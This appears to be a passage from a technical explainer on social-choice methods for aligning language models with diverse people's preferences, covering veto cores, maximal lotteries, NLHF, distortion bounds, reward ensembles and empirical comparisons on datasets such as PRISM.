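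Tied favourites also leave a choice between several procedurally fair policies. Caiata and colleagues choose the one with the highest product of people's *decision shares*, the total probability of each person's favourites. If one person's favourites are X and Y and another's are Y and Z, this rule picks Y, which gives both people a favourite every time. Under this rule, no group can use its proportional share of the probability to increase one member's decision share without reducing another's. When everyone has a single favourite, only one policy is procedurally fair, and it reproduces the vote shares.

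## Do volume-based rules carry over to language models?

Volume-based rules judge a policy by comparing it with random policies. With three responses or five warehouses, a random policy is a point drawn uniformly from the occupancy polytope. A language model's responses are strings, and nearly all possible strings are gibberish. If the developer counted them all, everyone would prefer any policy that writes sensible text to almost every random policy, so people would have no power to veto a sensible policy. The developer therefore has to decide which strings to count and how much weight to give each one.

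### Duplicates change the volume

Listing extra copies of C changes how people rank B, as earlier examples showed. Suppose the developer lists C twice, perhaps in two phrasings. The triangle of policies becomes a pyramid with corners at A, B and the two Cs. The policies that the seven prefer to B fill a smaller pyramid at corner A. It includes the whole edge from A to B but only 40% of each edge from A to a C, so its share of the volume is 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The seven therefore rank B at 84%. By the same method, the three rank it at 36%.

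| Responses listed | The seven's rank for B | The three's rank for B |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 60% |
| A, B, and C twice | 84% | 36% |
| 100 phrasings each of A, B and C | over 99% | over 99% |

The last row shows that listing every response equally often doesn't help. A random policy now spreads its probability over 300 strings, so almost every random policy gives A, B and C about a third of the time each. That mix is worth 0.53 to everyone, while B is worth 0.6. With so many strings, ranks mostly show whether a policy is better or worse than the average listed string. In the original example, the proportional veto core required answering B between 71% and 87% of the time and A otherwise. It now includes always answering B.

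Tokens add another ambiguity to how volume is measured. Suppose A starts with one word, and B and C both start with another. If we draw a random policy's next-word probabilities uniformly at each step, it answers A half the time on average. Always answering B then beats only 39% of random policies by the seven's rewards, but 77% by the three's.

Voting theorists call a rule *clone-proof* if adding copies of an option doesn't change the result. Pooled reward models aren't clone-proof, as an earlier section showed, and neither are volume-based rules. The Schulze rule, which is based on pairwise majorities, is clone-proof. The Habermas machine, which drafts group statements from people's written opinions, uses the Schulze rule to choose among its drafts.

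But ignoring copies can do harm. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral summaries, which voters consider interchangeable, and one summary that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, a clone-proof rule, which ignores copies, must select it. Under the veto core, any group of more than about 1% of voters who prefer the neutral summaries could block the insult, because they prefer 99% of what the model writes to it. Clone-proofness also covers only options that every voter treats as equivalent, so two similar texts don't count as clones if even one voter ranks them differently.

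### Ranking a response against a reference distribution

A natural replacement for volume is to choose a distribution over responses and rank each response by the share of that distribution it beats. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use the reference policy as the distribution and call the result the *calibrated reward*:

$$C(x,y)=\Pr_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,z)<r(x,y)\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,z)=r(x,y)\big]$$

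This score stays the same under any change to the rewards that preserves their order. It also stays the same if C is split into two phrasings whose combined probability equals C's. If no two responses tie, the scores of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also relies on this standard result.

Balashankar and colleagues calibrate one reward model at a time, but a developer could do the same for each person. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, the scores in the ten-person example are:

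| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Each of the three | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Average of all ten | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The averages are the Borda scores that pooled reward models follow, so maximising the sum of calibrated rewards brings back the Borda count.

Moving from volume to calibration loses information about how much people value B. Volume compares mixtures of responses with each other, so B's rank reflects how close it comes to a person's favourite. Under calibration, which compares single responses, B gets 0.50 whether it is worth 0.1 or 0.9. Max-min on calibrated rewards then can't distinguish B from a coin flip between A and C, or from the untrained reference policy. All three score 0.50 for everyone, although B gives everyone the highest return.

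The developer has to estimate the scores by sampling. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 responses per prompt from the reference policy. Their error bound implies a 95% probability that every estimate for a given prompt is within 0.14 of the true score. Getting within 0.01 would take about 18,000 samples per prompt. Any response that beats all 100 samples gets an estimated score of 1, no matter how much better it is, which limits what the model can learn about the best responses.

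Their experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models, with separate reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses. Training on calibrated rewards gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than other methods for helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same trade-off for summaries. Some systems generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward. When the researchers adjusted the calibrated reward for this, win rates with four responses were up to 3 points higher than the best competing method's for helpfulness and up to 8 points higher for summaries. These results show that calibration is practical for large models, but the researchers didn't combine different people's rewards.

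### A veto over texts

Chooi and colleagues define the proportional veto core relative to any distribution $D$ over texts. Probability under $D$ replaces volume in the earlier definition, and $\varepsilon$ is again a small tolerance. Their algorithm needs only samples from $D$ and answers from voters:

1. Draw a set of texts from $D$.
2. Pick a random voter and remove that voter's least favourite remaining text.
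3. Repeat the second step until one text is left.

To succeed with probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem calls for this many texts:

$$\tau=\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\log\left(\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\log\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\right)$$

The number of texts needed doesn't depend on how many voters or possible texts there are, but it is large. A tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure require about 10,800 texts and nearly as many questions, and the first voter would have to find the worst of all 10,800. Voters could compare two texts at a time instead, but the simplest way to do this takes about 58 million comparisons.

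No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. A sample of 30 texts has a 95% chance of *containing* a member of the core at this tolerance, but identifying one is harder. Suppose half the voters prefer one text, half prefer another, and $D$ produces one of them slightly more often. If the gap is large enough relative to the tolerance, only the more common text is in the core. Determining which text is more common takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

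Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. On each of six political topics, Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play 100 voters with varied personas, write a statement for each voter and rank all 100 statements from each voter's perspective. Each voting rule saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. They then measured the chosen statement's *critical ε*, the smallest tolerance at which it belongs to the core for all 100 voters and statements. Zero is best, and a value of 0.28 could mean, for example, that 60% of the voters all prefer the same 68% of the statements to the chosen one.

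A rule in which everyone vetoes at the same speed averaged 0.0014 or less on every topic. On abortion, the most polarised topic, Borda averaged 0.008, Schulze 0.011 and plurality 0.087. Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics.

A GPT model also wrote its own common-ground statement. The table shows the average critical ε on abortion, first for voters drawn from all the personas and then for conservative voters only.

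| Method | All personas | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous veto | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 |
| Model given 20 voters' personas | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |

The model did well for the general population but often did worse than chance for conservatives. This is a warning against simply asking a model what everyone could accept. But the comparison favours the veto rule, because the researchers scored every method by the property that rule is designed to satisfy. They also asked each persona for a "bridging statement", so the options were already attempts at compromise.

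### Who chooses the distribution?

The ten-person example shows how much depends on $D$. Suppose the group must choose a single response and the tolerance is negligible. The three can block A only if B and C together have a probability above 70%. The seven can block B only if A has a probability above 30%, and they can block C only if A and B together do. The core therefore selects:

- A, if $D$ produces A more than 30% of the time
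- C, if $D$ produces C more than 70% of the time
- B, in most other cases

Whoever chooses $D$ can therefore get any of the three responses without changing anyone's preferences. The choice of $D$ also affects how many voters it takes to block the insulting summaries. If the model wrote insults 99% of the time, a group would need more than 99% of the voters to block them.

In ordinary RLHF, the developer makes this choice by training the reference policy. Chooi and colleagues say the distribution should be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest a base model, one without later fine-tuning, because an earlier study found such models more politically moderate. Another option, which they used in their experiments, is to pick a random voter and have a model write from that person's point of view.

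Drawing texts from the voters can count the majority twice, because the majority has more votes and also supplies more of the texts that determine what a vote can block. If each of the ten people supplies their favourite response, $D$ produces A 70% of the time and C 30%, so the core selects A. If all ten are instead asked for a compromise and suggest B, the core selects B, so the outcome depends on the wording of the request as much as on the voting rule.

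### Fair lotteries over token sequences

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, avoid volume by treating text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and a complete statement is a path through a tree. Each person $i$ has a language model, $\pi_i$, prompted with their opinion, and their utility for a statement is the probability that $\pi_i$ assigns to it.

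Their fairness condition for a lottery over statements is the *ex-ante core*. Let $U_i(p)$ be person $i$'s expected utility from lottery $p$. A group $S$ of the $n$ people blocks $p$ if there is another lottery $p'$ such that

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(p')\ \ge\ U_i(p)\quad\text{for every } i\in S$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member. In other words, the group would do better if it controlled only its own share of the probability and got nothing from the rest.

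The lottery with the highest Nash welfare is always in this core, provided it gives everyone a positive utility. At the maximum, shifting a little probability towards any other lottery $p'$ can't raise the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{U_i(p')}{U_i(p)}\le n$$

If $S$ could block $p$, each member's ratio would be at least $n/|S|$ and one would be higher, so the group's ratios alone would add up to more than $n$.

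With the original rewards as utilities, the ex-ante core in the ten-person example consists of policies that answer B between 50% and 75% of the time and A otherwise. The Nash policy answers B 75% of the time. The seven would block "always B", which gives them 0.6, because answering A with their 70% share gives them 0.7. Unlike the veto core, the ex-ante core depends on where each person's zero is.

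Once the developer has the best lottery, turning it into a policy is simple. The probability of each next token is the probability that a statement drawn from the lottery continues with that token, given the text so far. Blair and Larson tested this on a tree with three choices at each of four steps, which has only 81 complete paths. No group could block the Nash policy, but groups could block a uniform policy and one that maximised total utility, and blocking these became easier as preferences became more polarised.

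The method has to list every statement, which is impossible for ordinary text. Even with only two choices per token, there are about $10^{30}$ possible 100-token statements. Blair and Larson suggest choosing blocks of several tokens from a limited set. The result is then in the core only relative to the statements that remain. They also prove that the loss of Nash welfare has no upper limit, because the restriction may remove the one statement everybody likes.

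Using probability as utility also brings back the problem of duplicates. Suppose a person's model expresses one idea 80% of the time, in 100 equally likely phrasings, and another idea 20% of the time, always in the same words. Each phrasing of the first idea has a utility of 0.008, while the second idea has a utility of 0.2, which is 25 times higher. Dividing by a reference model's probability, as direct preference optimisation does, would reduce this distortion if the reference model distributed its probability similarly.

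### Searching for one statement

When a group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson look for the one with the highest log-probability under the model of the person who likes it least. They have no fairness guarantee for this case. They search either with beam search, which keeps the few most promising partial statements at each step, or with a method that looks several tokens ahead before choosing the next one.

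They scored statements by *perplexity*, which is lower when a person's model gives the text a higher average probability per token, and reported the worst score across people. In the main test, on three topics, this score averaged 2.9 for beam search, 4.2 for lookahead, 6.4 for the best of four ordinary samples and 9.7 for a prompted version of the Habermas machine. But the same Llama model wrote the statements, represented the people and calculated the scores.

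In another test, Gemma 2 wrote the statements and other models also evaluated them. GPT-4.1 ranked six methods on behalf of each person, and the last column shows the average of the worst ranks.

| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 samples | 7.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Best of 5 samples | 9.8 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Beam search | 7.8 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
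| Lookahead | 8.0 | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| Habermas machine | 17.1 | 12.5 | 5.4 |

Best of 50 did best on every measure. The advantage of beam search over best of 5 disappeared when Llama was used to calculate the perplexity. The link to real preferences is also weak. For 42 people who rated statements about abortion, the probabilities from a model prompted with each person's opinion had only a fairly low correlation with that person's ratings. The correlation improved when the prompt included more of the person's opinion.

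### Which guarantees still hold?

For any finite list of strings, some policy is guaranteed to give everyone a volumetric rank of at least 37%. But the proof uses the centroid, which would give every listed string the same probability and so is useless for text.

The guarantee fails if people instead rank single responses against a reference distribution. Suppose the distribution contains ten equally likely responses and each of ten people has a different least favourite. Whichever response the developer chooses, somebody ranks it at 5%, because it beats no other response and its tie with itself counts as half. If the policy can choose responses at random and is scored by each person's average calibrated reward, everyone can be guaranteed 0.5, but the reference policy already achieves that without training.

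Alamdari and colleagues proved their results for problems whose states and actions a developer can list, and tested them only on the small warehouse problem. More recently, Dong and colleagues cited language-model responses as a motivation but still measured sets of candidates by number or volume. The ex-ante core also requires a list of all candidate statements.

The sampling theorem of Chooi and colleagues is the main exception, since it holds for any distribution over texts and any number of voters. But the procedure selects one text on one topic, so a developer would have to repeat it for every prompt. A developer could instead treat whole trained models as the candidates, as Chaudhury and colleagues did for image classifiers. People would then have to compare models by their behaviour across many prompts, and the developer would have to choose a distribution over models.

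## What if majorities between responses replace rewards?

A developer can skip reward functions and choose a policy directly from the share of people who prefer each response to each alternative. Pooled reward models start from the same shares, but they compress them into one score per response, which produces the Borda ranking. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows how this compression can override a majority. Suppose two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Three of the five people like blue best, but red gets seven pairwise votes to blue's six, so a pooled reward model ranks red first. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two.

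### When majorities form a cycle

A response that beats every other response by majority is a *Condorcet winner*. There may not be one, even if each person has a consistent ranking. Suppose ten new people fall into three groups:

- four rank the responses A, B, C
- three rank them B, C, A
- three rank them C, A, B

A beats B by 7 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 4. If the policy always gives one of these responses, a majority would prefer another.

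A *maximal lottery* avoids this by choosing probabilities. Let $M(y,z)$ be the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. A distribution $p$ is a maximal lottery if

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every response } z$$

Here the margins are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery picks A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Against B, the lottery gains 0.4 × 0.4 from when it picks A and loses 0.4 × 0.4 from when it picks C, so the two tie. It also ties with A and C, so no other distribution beats it. A pooled reward model would rank A first, although six of the ten people prefer C to A.

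With maximal lotteries, extra support can make a response less likely to be chosen. Suppose one of the people who like C best had ranked the responses C, B, A instead of C, A, B. The lottery would then choose A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each. If that person moved A up to second place, A's probability would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 40%. Someone whose true ranking is C, B, A can therefore gain by reporting C, A, B instead.

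Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the other responses' probabilities, which is an advantage over Borda and the volume-based rules. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can still matter. If A and B tie exactly, adding a slightly improved version of B that narrowly beats both gives the new response all the probability.

### A game between two policies

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) applies the same idea to a language model. Two policies each answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its response. The developer looks for the policy with the best worst case:

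$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

The game is symmetric, so the solution wins at least half the time against any opponent. For a single prompt, without a KL penalty, it is a maximal lottery. "Nash" refers to the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing. Nash welfare, the product of people's returns, is an unrelated concept and can lead to a very different policy.

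Developers approximate the equilibrium by training a model against its own earlier versions. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, Direct Nash Optimization, in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each round, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and an annotator model scores them and a response from a stronger model. The method keeps pairs with a large gap in score and trains the model on them with DPO. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%.

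This shows that the training is practical, but not that it settles disagreements between people. A single annotator model scored the responses, and scores always produce a consistent ranking, so a majority cycle could not arise. GPT-4o was the annotator, the stronger model and the judge. The theory guarantees convergence only for an even mixture of the policies from every round, but Tsai and colleagues kept only one of those policies.

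### How much welfare can be lost

Majorities don't reflect how strongly people feel, so a policy based on them may have a low total return. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the worst case by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the chosen policy. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(z)))$, where $\kappa$ sets how sharply choices follow utilities. At $\kappa=5$, people pick a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time.

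With unlimited comparisons but only one per person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

which is about $\kappa/2$ when choices are sharp. The maximal lottery achieves exactly this bound. For pooled RLHF without a KL penalty, the distortion is at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large, and at most the square of the bound.

| $\kappa$ | Maximal lottery | Pooled RLHF, upper limit |
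|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. At $\kappa=5$, suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while 80% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every response then wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and a tiny change in the group sizes makes the split exact. The special response is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08, but nobody can tell from the comparisons which response is special.

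The proof for the maximal lottery is also short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is $\kappa/4$, and it rises by $\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12$ between a utility difference of 0 and one of 1. Using straight lines with these two slopes to bound the curve gives, for average utilities $U$,

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\ \le\ \tfrac{\kappa}{4}\,U(\pi)-\big(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12\big)\,U(\pi')$$

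The maximal lottery wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left side is therefore at least zero when $\pi'$ is that policy, and rearranging gives the bound.

This argument still works when the developer requires both policies to stay close to the reference policy. With a KL penalty, NLHF therefore keeps the same bound relative to the best policy that is no further from the reference policy than NLHF's policy is.

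Pooled RLHF loses its guarantee, and its distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. Suppose almost everyone values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, while two people in ten thousand value only *b*. At $\kappa=10$, *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does, because *b*'s few supporters almost always choose it over *c*. If nearly all the comparisons involve *c*, the reward model scores *b* above *a*. This does no harm while the policy can choose *c*. But if the reference policy gives *c* so rarely that the KL penalty keeps the trained policy from choosing it, training favours *b* over *a*, even though *b*'s average value is about 1/500 of *a*'s.

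The example relies on comparisons between responses very unlike the reference policy's own. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that RLHF does much better if the developer draws both responses in each comparison from the reference policy and caps the fitted rewards. Its distortion then grows only in proportion to $\kappa$, as NLHF's does, though with a different constant. The exponential result is therefore a stronger argument for collecting comparisons carefully than for abandoning reward models.

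### The majority takes everything

In the original ten-person example, A beats both B and C by 7 to 3. The maximal lottery is therefore A alone, and three people get nothing. With a 51 to 49 vote, the 49 would also get nothing. Low distortion doesn't prevent this, because it concerns the average, and A has the highest total return in the example. If majorities shift from prompt to prompt, most people win some of the time, but anyone in the minority on every prompt always loses.

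A KL penalty makes the result less extreme. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the equilibrium answers A 79% of the time, B 13% and C 8%, so each of the three gets 0.16. But this protection comes from the reference policy, and it almost disappears at $\beta=0.01$.

### Giving each favourite its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each response's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. Random dictatorship does this exactly, but you can't work out people's favourites from pairwise shares. In the ten-person example, the pairwise results would be the same if four people ranked the responses A, B, C, three ranked them A, C, B, and three ranked them B, C, A. The three dissenters would then like B best instead of C.

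The data do set an upper limit. If 70% of people prefer A to B, at most 30% can like B best. The limit for response $y$ is its worst pairwise result, and the rule makes probabilities proportional to these limits:

$$u(y)=\min_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z),\qquad \pi(y)=\frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}$$

The limits in the example are 0.7 for A and 0.3 each for B and C. The policy therefore answers A 54% of the time and B and C 23% each. Kim, Zhang and colleagues prove that it satisfies four axioms:

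- *Monotonicity*: moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy favours it.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: each response's probability is at least some positive fraction of the share of people who like it best. In the example, this fraction is 1/1.3, or 77%.
- *Population-bounded manipulability*: if a share $w$ of people have the same favourite, they can't raise its probability above $(1+w)/2$ by lying.

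The second axiom compares pairs of responses, so it doesn't make the policy Pareto optimal. The policy here sometimes answers A and sometimes C. If it replaced all its C answers and an equal number of its A answers with B, everyone's return would rise, from 0.68 to 0.72 for each of the seven and from 0.37 to 0.42 for each of the three. The fourth axiom covers only people's favourite responses. By claiming to prefer A to B, the three could raise the probability of their favourite, C, from 23% to 30%, but the policy would stop answering B and the return of each of the three would fall from 0.37 to 0.30.

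The third axiom also becomes weak when there are many responses. With $m$ responses, no method based on pairwise shares can always guarantee a fraction above $2/m$. The axiom rules out always choosing a Condorcet winner, since that gives everyone else's favourite zero probability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves the policy from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner.

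In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF and NLHF beat a random film about 77–78% of the time, but each gave zero probability to at least one film that was somebody's favourite. The proportional rule beat a random film only 60% of the time, but gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share. In experiments fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this trade-off between win rate and proportionality was clear for invented questions about favourite colours but much weaker for ordinary prompts. With simulated raters who differed in expertise, the smallest fraction of a proportional share was 14% under the proportional rule and 13% under DPO.

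### Several reward models that disagree as people do

Another approach is to keep the disagreement instead of resolving it. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a small set, or *ensemble*, of weighted reward models. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher matches the share of people who prefer it. The developer trains a policy for each model and can then show users several answers, let them pick a policy, or draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights.

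Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, but a small one can come close. If we drew *k* people at random and used their true reward functions, the expected squared error for any pair of responses would be at most $1/(4k)$, so some set of 25 reward functions has an average squared error of 0.01 or less. Nobody observes those functions, so the researchers add one model at a time, training each to correct the remaining error. On four datasets with several annotators per comparison, ensembles of two to four models built from Llama 3 8B matched vote shares better than any single model that always picks one side. Such a model is a fairly easy baseline, because a single reward model can also predict a 70–30 split through its Bradley-Terry probabilities.

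Calibration doesn't determine which views the ensemble contains. In the ten-person example, both sets of rankings described above are perfectly calibrated, but only one includes anyone who ranks C first. The table shows the results if the developer draws a policy at random from each ensemble, with the earlier Nash welfare policy for comparison.

| Rule | A, B, C | Return of each of the seven | Return of each of the three |
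|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Population-proportional | 54%, 23%, 23% | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Ensemble with the true rankings | 70%, 0%, 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ensemble with the other rankings | 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Nash welfare | 25%, 75%, 0% | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove models with extreme views without losing too much calibration. But they measure extremity by how often a model disagrees with a randomly chosen person, which also penalises ordinary minorities. At the strictest setting their theorem allows, the three people's true reward function would count as an outlier.

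### A guarantee for every group

A model that is told which groups a user belongs to can give different users different mixtures of responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this to protect every group on a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. Its method, GLHF, needs only one comparison per person. It keeps a separate lottery over responses for each group and answers a user with a weighted mixture of the lotteries for that user's groups. After each comparison, it updates the lotteries and weights of that person's groups.

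As comparisons accumulate, each group's distortion, measured against the best single lottery for that group, falls to at most the bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

The guarantee is stronger for like-minded groups. Let $W_k(\pi)$ be group $k$'s average utility, $W_k^*$ its average utility under its own best lottery, and $\text{Res}_k$ the extra utility its members would get on average if each received their personal favourite. With enough data,

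$$W_k(\pi)\ \ge\ W_k^*-\left(\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}-1\right)\text{Res}_k$$

If everyone in a group has the same favourite and the KL limit allows it, $\text{Res}_k$ is zero and the group loses nothing. In the ten-person example, the seven would get A and the three would get C.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF, 1.28 with NLHF and 1.12 with a random choice, so NLHF served that group worse than no training. On six answers to a science question, with ratings simulated by a language model, the figures were 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for NLHF and 1.74 for a random choice.

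These results are better than the theory guarantees. With about 3,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees only that no rival lottery beats GLHF by a margin of more than 0.85 across the whole population, where the largest possible margin is 1. It gives no guarantee for a group one tenth the size of the population.

GLHF also avoids the hardest part of the problem by giving different people different answers. If group membership doesn't help predict what people want, its guarantee is no better than a single maximal lottery's. When a response affects everyone, the seven and the three still have to share one policy.

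## Which objective serves diverse groups best in experiments?

The tests of max-min training and the warehouse experiment used simulated people. Researchers have since compared some aggregation rules using real people's recorded opinions or choices. These comparisons don't identify a best objective, because some find differences too small to distinguish from chance and others change whose preferences count rather than how to combine them.

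### What the datasets record

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models. They asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about the person's values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The ratings therefore give some information about strength of preference, although one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's. Because people wrote their own prompts, the data rarely show how different people rate the same response.

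The Community Alignment dataset fills that gap with enough data to estimate many individuals' preferences separately. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to pick the best of four responses, which produced 233,319 comparisons. The median annotator supplied 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts.

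The third source contains opinions instead of ratings. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023) collects 2,556 multiple-choice survey questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, the data give the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer. A developer can use these data to check whether a model predicts a country's opinions, but they don't show which chatbot responses people there would like.

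### Demographic groups hide much of the disagreement

A max-min objective over groups protects a minority only if the groups separate people who disagree. Suppose ten countries each have the same mix as the ten-person example, with seven people who like A best and three who like C best. Always answering A gives every country an average return of 0.7, and always answering B gives every country 0.6. Max-min over countries therefore chooses A, just as the sum does, and the 30 people who like C best get a return of 0.

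Real countries are partly like this. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among responses that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones. In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values. A person's country therefore predicts little about which response they want.

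PRISM gives only indirect evidence about other demographic labels. Kirk and colleagues tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth predicted what people talked about. About 11% of the estimated effects were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 1% expected by chance, so identity has some influence on topics. Groups also ranked the models differently. For example, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall. But random samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. None of these figures measures how much of the disagreement over responses is explained by demographic labels.

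The choice of responses can also hide disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that four responses drawn independently from the same model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values in one go raised this to 60%.

They then tested whether training on PRISM's prompts could teach a model particular values. GPT-4o chose the preferred responses and judged the results. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original responses beat the same models before fine-tuning only about half the time, while those fine-tuned on deliberately varied responses won about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o's errors can't easily explain the difference, because it judged both conditions.

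This limits what an experiment on PRISM can show about objectives. If the data contain almost no responses that a minority would like, estimates of that minority's rewards will be poor, and max-min training can do little to help that group. Community Alignment used the varied method for three of the four opening responses in each conversation.

### Averages and minimums across countries

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared aggregation rules on the survey data. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and treated each country as a group. Their setting is *federated*, meaning each group's data stay on its own computer and only its reward scores reach the central server.

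Gemma reads a survey question and either predicts the share of people who will choose each answer or ranks the answers by popularity. The prompt doesn't name a country, so Gemma has to make one prediction for all of them. A small model for each country predicts how people there would answer and scores Gemma's output against that prediction. The server combines the scores into one reward and updates Gemma with PPO. The combined reward is the average, the minimum or the maximum of the countries' scores, or an adaptive mixture that gives more weight to countries with low scores so far.

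The ranking task has the clearest results. The table shows models trained on a score that gives points for each answer in the right position, with more points for the top positions and a maximum score of 1.

| Rule | Average score | Worst country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
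| Supervised training only | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |

Under the adaptive rule, the worst-served country scored 0.45, slightly less than under plain averaging. Srewa and colleagues write that the adaptive rule did best for that country, with a score of about 0.61, but that figure is the average score in their table. Training on the minimum is meant to help the worst-served country, yet it scored lowest of the four rules for that country. It takes the minimum separately for each answer, so it doesn't directly maximise the country's expected score. The four rules' scores for the worst-served country differ by only 0.03 and are reported without error bars, so they don't establish a ranking.

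In the prediction task, some of the rewards are distances between the predicted and target shares, so lower is better. Under the published formulas, "minimum" would pick the country that the model serves best, and PPO would push the predictions away from the targets. But the average distance fell from 0.10 to about 0.05, so the code must have reversed the sign somewhere. If it did so before combining the countries' scores, "minimum" picks the worst-served country as usual, but if it did so afterwards, "minimum" and "maximum" swap roles. It is unclear from the paper which happened. The paper's table also gives the supervised baseline a worst-country distance of 0.08, which is lower than its average of 0.10. That is impossible if both figures describe the same countries.

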